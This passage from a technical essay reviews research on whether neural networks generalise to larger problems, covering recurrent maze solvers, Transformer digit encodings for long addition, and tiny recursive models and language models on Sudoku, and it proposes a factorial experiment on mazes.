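| Tiny Recursive Model, attention version | Yes, unless the problem contains new symbols |
| Tiny Recursive Model, MLP version | No, because it combines positions using weights specific to each |

A larger maze contains no new symbols, whereas a larger Sudoku does. This is probably one reason the best results on generalising to unseen sizes from raw input are for mazes and strings of digits.

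### One block, repeated for longer

In a prefix-sum task, the input is a string of bits, and each output bit is 1 if the number of ones so far is odd. The input 1, 0, 1, 1 gives 1, 1, 0, 1. The last output bit depends on every input bit, so a network that passes information between neighbouring positions needs more steps for longer strings.

In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained convolutional networks on this task and on mazes. Each network repeats a block of four layers. The recurrent version uses the same weights in every repetition, while the feed-forward version has separate weights for each. Nothing else differs in training, so the comparison isolates the effect of sharing weights.

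After training on 32-bit strings, recurrent networks with 44 layers solved 31.0% of 40-bit strings and feed-forward networks of the same depth solved 24.8%, so sharing weights alone helped only a little. Its main benefit is that a recurrent network can run its block more times at test time, which raised accuracy above 90%. Networks trained on 9×9 mazes with 20 iterations solved about half of the 13×13 test mazes, and five more iterations at test time raised this to over 70%.

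These networks got worse if they ran for much too long. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, call this overthinking and made two changes to prevent it. The first, recall, gives the block the original problem again at every iteration. If x is the problem and s(k) is the network's internal state after k iterations, the update changes from

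s(k) = r(s(k − 1))

to

s(k) = r(s(k − 1), x)

The other change, progressive loss, affects training. The program runs the network for a random number of iterations, treats the resulting state as a new starting point, and trains the network to reach the solution after a further random number. The network then cannot rely on knowing which iteration it is in. Bansal and colleagues tested the changes separately and together:

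| Network | 512-bit strings, after training on 32 bits | 59×59 mazes, after training on 9×9 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 0% | Failed |
| Progressive loss only | A handful solved | Failed |
| Recall only | About 97%, with twice as many iterations | 83% |
| Both | 97% | 97% |

Progressive loss is useful only in combination with recall, so an experiment that tried it alone would have dismissed it.

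The networks need extra iterations here because each layer passes information only to neighbouring positions. An iteration has five layers, so information about the first bit needs roughly 100 iterations to reach the 512th. A network limited to the 30 iterations used in training could get the last bit right only by chance. The best networks took about 200 iterations.

Bansal and colleagues also ran their maze network for 2,000 iterations on 100 mazes of size 201×201, and it solved 74. Twenty of its 26 failures had a single wrong pixel out of 166,464. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) later tested the released network on only 32 mazes per size. The network solved every 9×9 maze at every iteration from 25 to 120, so running longer did no harm. Its accuracy on 33×33 mazes was still rising at iteration 120.

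These results are stronger than those of the 2019 Neural Logic Machines in one respect, the increase in problem size from training to testing. A 9×9 maze has 25 junctions and a 59×59 maze has 900, so the number of objects grows 36-fold, and the solution paths also get longer. Dong and colleagues' path-finding test used graphs with at most about four times as many nodes as the largest training graphs, and its routes were always four steps long.

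A network can do well on problems larger than those it trained on and still fail on even larger ones. In a side experiment, Bansal and colleagues penalised slow solutions by giving later iterations more weight in the training loss. The resulting maze networks scored over 99% in training and 93.8% at 33×33, but solved no 59×59 mazes.

The maze networks receive only a picture, but their filters combine each pixel with its neighbours in the same way everywhere. This amounts to a lifted rule over the relation Adjacent(c, d), which the designer has built into the architecture instead of the input. The approach works because adjacency in the picture is the relation that matters in a maze. It would not help with a family tree given as a list, where a parent and child can occupy any two positions.

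### Larger mazes and different mazes

All the mazes in these experiments had exactly one route between any two points, and the start was always at a dead end. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) lifted these restrictions. They tested Bansal and colleagues' released network and PI-Net, which is designed to repeat its computation until its internal state settles.

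With 3,000 iterations, Bansal and colleagues' network solved all 100 test mazes of the original kind at every size up to 99×99, a better result than first reported. But when the start could have several openings, its accuracy at 9×9, the training size, fell from 100% to 72%, and PI-Net's fell from 100% to 94%. The failure rate stayed about the same as the mazes grew, so tests on larger mazes of the original kind could not have revealed the problem.

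Loops hurt performance more, and running the network for longer did not help. Its mistakes suggest that it had learned dead-end filling, a simple method that repeatedly fills in any square with at most one unfilled neighbour, except the start and the target. This leaves only the solution in a maze without loops, but every square in a loop keeps two unfilled neighbours, so the loop is never filled in. Over 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops, the network's output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, including the wrong answers.

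Dead-end filling is a lifted rule, because it refers to no particular square and works at any size. It solves every training maze but not mazes in general. A network that received Adjacent(c, d) as a predicate could learn the same rule just as easily, so the failure on loops comes from the training data and is little evidence about raw input. The network also doesn't match dead-end filling exactly, because the rule handles a start with several openings and the network often doesn't.

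Knutson and colleagues then trained new networks on 9×9 mazes that included some loops. Even a very small proportion of loops greatly improved overall accuracy, but as the proportion increased, the networks became worse at solving larger mazes.

### Matching digits in long sums

Transformers have a different difficulty with length. In the sum 57 + 68, a Transformer has to add the 7 to the 8 and the 5 to the 6. If its position encoding only counts symbols from left to right, the distance between matching digits depends on how long the numbers are. A network trained on short sums can learn the distances in those sums and fail on slightly longer ones.

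Sean McLeish and colleagues showed in 2024 that a different encoding largely removes this problem. It gives each digit a learned vector for its place within its number, so the 7 and the 8 share one vector and the 5 and the 6 share another. During training, the numbering starts from a random value, so the vectors for later places are trained too. Nandwani and colleagues similarly prepared spare vectors for unseen digits. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, the best networks added 100-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy. In the same year, Hanseul Cho and colleagues assigned the same position to digits in the same place in both numbers and the answer, and their networks generalised from 30 digits in training to 200 in testing.

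The order of the digits also matters. In these experiments the answer begins with the ones digit, and the network can read the digits it has already written. It can use the three digits at the previous place to work out whether to carry, so each new digit takes only a few inference steps however long the sum is.

Random sums are also a weak test of carrying. A carry passes through a place only if the two digits there add up to 9, which happens one time in ten. A network that could pass a carry through at most three further places would still get about 99.6% of random 100-digit sums right but would fail on 99,999 + 1.

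Such an encoding belongs with relational predicates when the question is whether networks can discover the relevant relations themselves. Whenever two digits share a vector, the network can read off the relation SamePlace(i, j), which a person chose because addition depends on it. Hathidara and Pandey's isSubMat predicate plays the same part in Sudoku by identifying which cells belong together. The encoding requires less prior knowledge, since a counter that restarts at each number is enough to produce it, and it contains no rules for adding or carrying. It also supplies vectors rather than a table of truth values, so the network still has to learn what to do with them. Its success shows that a network can learn the rest of the addition rule once someone has lined up the digits.

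### Tiny recursive networks on hard Sudoku

Two networks from 2025 receive no such help with Sudoku. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced one of them, along with Sudoku-Extreme, a benchmark of 9×9 puzzles with about 56 empty cells on average. Training uses only 1,000 puzzles, plus variants made by changes that preserve the rules, such as relabelling the digits. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model has 27 million weights in two recurrent modules, one of which updates more often than the other. It solved 55.0% of the test puzzles.

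The Tiny Recursive Model, from *Less is More* (2025), replaces the two modules with one two-layer network. It keeps a current answer and a separate working state. In each cycle, it updates the working state six times and then uses it to revise the answer. Three cycles make one step, and the model runs for up to 16 steps, for a maximum of 336 passes through the two layers, or 672 layers in all. Training compares the answer with the solution after every step but adjusts the weights using only the most recent computation, which keeps memory use low.

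There are two versions. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) reports that the one with attention has 7 million weights and solved 74.7% of Sudoku-Extreme, while the one that mixes cells with an MLP (a small fully connected network) has 5 million and solved 87.4%. The MLP version did better at 9×9 but cannot run at any other size. It also did poorly on other kinds of task, which suggests that it benefited from weights fitted to one particular layout.

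Much of the success comes from repetition. Freinschlag and colleagues trained with 16 steps, then varied the number at test time. The attention version of the Tiny Recursive Model solved 2.5% of boards after one step, 71.9% after 16 and 79.8% after 128.

These networks have not learned the rules in a general form. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) found that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model can fail even on a 9×9 board with a single empty cell. It also found that giving the model relabelled versions of a puzzle improves its accuracy. Relabelling doesn't change a puzzle's logic, so a model that treated all digits alike would gain nothing from it.

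Only Freinschlag and colleagues tested the two models on another board size. Neither model solved any of the 4×4 boards. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model filled 29% of the empty cells correctly and the Tiny Recursive Model 46%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four digits.

Successors have since nearly solved the benchmark. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) lists one that reaches 97% by running several networks and keeping the answer of whichever stops first, and another that reaches 99.9% by repeatedly removing noise from a draft solution. So a network can learn to solve hard 9×9 Sudokus almost perfectly without row, column and box predicates. But these scores are all for the board size used in training, and results on 4×4 boards show that such scores may be a poor guide to accuracy on other sizes.

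### Language models on Sudoku

Language models read a puzzle as text, so they can accept a board of any size that fits into their input. In Freinschlag and colleagues' tests, GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model that could not run code, solved every 4×4 board and 21.7% of the 9×9 boards, but gave no usable answers at 16×16 or 25×25. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) repeats 2025 scores of 0% for language models on Sudoku-Extreme, including one for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (2025) found that models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek all failed on Sudoku. However, it tried the slower reasoning models on only ten puzzles, and a model with a true success rate of about 25% could plausibly fail all ten.

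*Sudoku-Bench* (Seely, Imajuku and colleagues, 2025) tests models on puzzles that are harder than ordinary Sudoku because they add unusual rules, often different ones for each puzzle. In an example from Sakana AI (2025), the company behind the benchmark, any two neighbouring cells along a drawn line must contain one even and one odd digit. The best models of May 2025 solved fewer than 15% of the puzzles unaided. By March 2026 the leading score on the 9×9 puzzles was 25.7%, from GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, according to a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these figures don't show what current language models can do.

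The benchmark provides little evidence about generalisation to unseen problem sizes. It mainly tests whether a model can apply a relation it has only just read about, which a Neural Logic Machine cannot do without new weights.

Whether a model may run code also affects what its score measures. A model that works in text has to make every deduction itself and notice its own mistakes. Sakana AI describes models that filled in digits consistently until a contradiction appeared near the end, then offered a nearly complete grid or declared the puzzle faulty. A model with code can write a short program that passes the constraints to an exact solver, which makes the deductions. For ordinary Sudoku, the model can then change the board size by changing one number. Success at 25×25 would show that the model had stated the rules correctly. That is useful evidence that it knows them in a lifted form,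 but not that it can chain the deductions.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

A Neural Logic Machine differs from a convolutional network or a language model in its input, weight sharing, number of iterations and training curriculum, and any of these could explain a difference in scores. Even the memory network that received the same facts differed from the Neural Logic Machine in several other ways.

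A factorial experiment would vary each factor independently and try every combination. Mazes suit this well, because size, path length and loops can vary separately. The factors would be:

- Relations: the network receives either the maze as a list of squares with row and column numbers, or a table of Adjacent(c, d).
- Weight sharing: all squares share the same weights, or each has its own.
- Iterations: the number stays as in training, or grows with the maze.
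- Curriculum: all training mazes are 9×9, or they grow gradually from 5×5 to 9×9.

This gives 16 combinations. Half of them have separate weights for each square, so they have no trained weights for the extra squares of a larger maze and are certain to fail there. That leaves eight combinations worth testing on larger mazes. With ten training runs each, that makes 80 runs, which is feasible for networks this small.

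The raw-input network should be a Transformer, since a convolutional network already has adjacency built into its architecture. All the networks should have about the same number of weights and the same training mazes. Further runs with a scrambled adjacency table would test whether any benefit comes from having the right relations rather than just from having more input. The results should include the share of runs that master 9×9 mazes, then the accuracy of those runs on larger mazes, on longer paths at the same size, and on mazes with loops.

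Salvatori, Forasassi and colleagues (2026) come closest to such an experiment in *Tiny Recursive Message Passing*. They vary whether the network receives a graph of which cells constrain each other, and whether it is trained with the recursive procedure used for the Tiny Recursive Model or with the older method of tracking the whole computation from start to finish.

On Sudoku-Extreme, a network of about 32,000 weights that combined the graph with recursive training solved 98.7% of puzzles. Two networks of the same size did worse: a Recurrent Relational Network, which had the graph but the older training, solved 13.2%, and a recursive Transformer without the graph also fell short of the combination. At 16,000 weights, the combination still solved about 99%, while no comparison network exceeded 20%. Both the graph and recursive training therefore matter in very small networks. But recursive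 Transformers with 800,000 weights come close to a perfect score without the graph, so at a fixed board size the relations mainly reduce the number of weights a network needs.

The clearest result on larger boards comes from the N-Queens puzzle, in which N chess queens must be placed on an N×N board so that none attacks another. Both networks received the same graph, in which each cell belongs to a row, a column and two diagonals, and both trained on 10×10 boards. At 16×16, the best recursively trained network solved 63% of boards on average. The Recurrent Relational Network solved 2% after training with 64 rounds of messages and 26% after training with 128. Both networks had the same relations and weight sharing, so the training procedure made the difference. Recursive training was not reliable, however, as one configuration averaged 57% at 16×16 with a standard deviation of 34 points between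 runs.

Salvatori and colleagues also trained a network on 30×30 mazes, and it solved 81% of 90×90 mazes and 47% of 120×120 mazes. Bansal and colleagues' convolutional network handled a much wider range of sizes using only images. The two sets of mazes differ too much for a direct comparison, but there is no sign in the scores that an explicit graph helps a maze solver scale to larger mazes.

Salvatori and colleagues describe the recursive Transformers as tied to a fixed input size, so they could compare networks with and without the graph only on boards of the training size. The missing test, a network without the graph on larger boards, matters most for predicates because it is needed to measure what relations contribute at those sizes.
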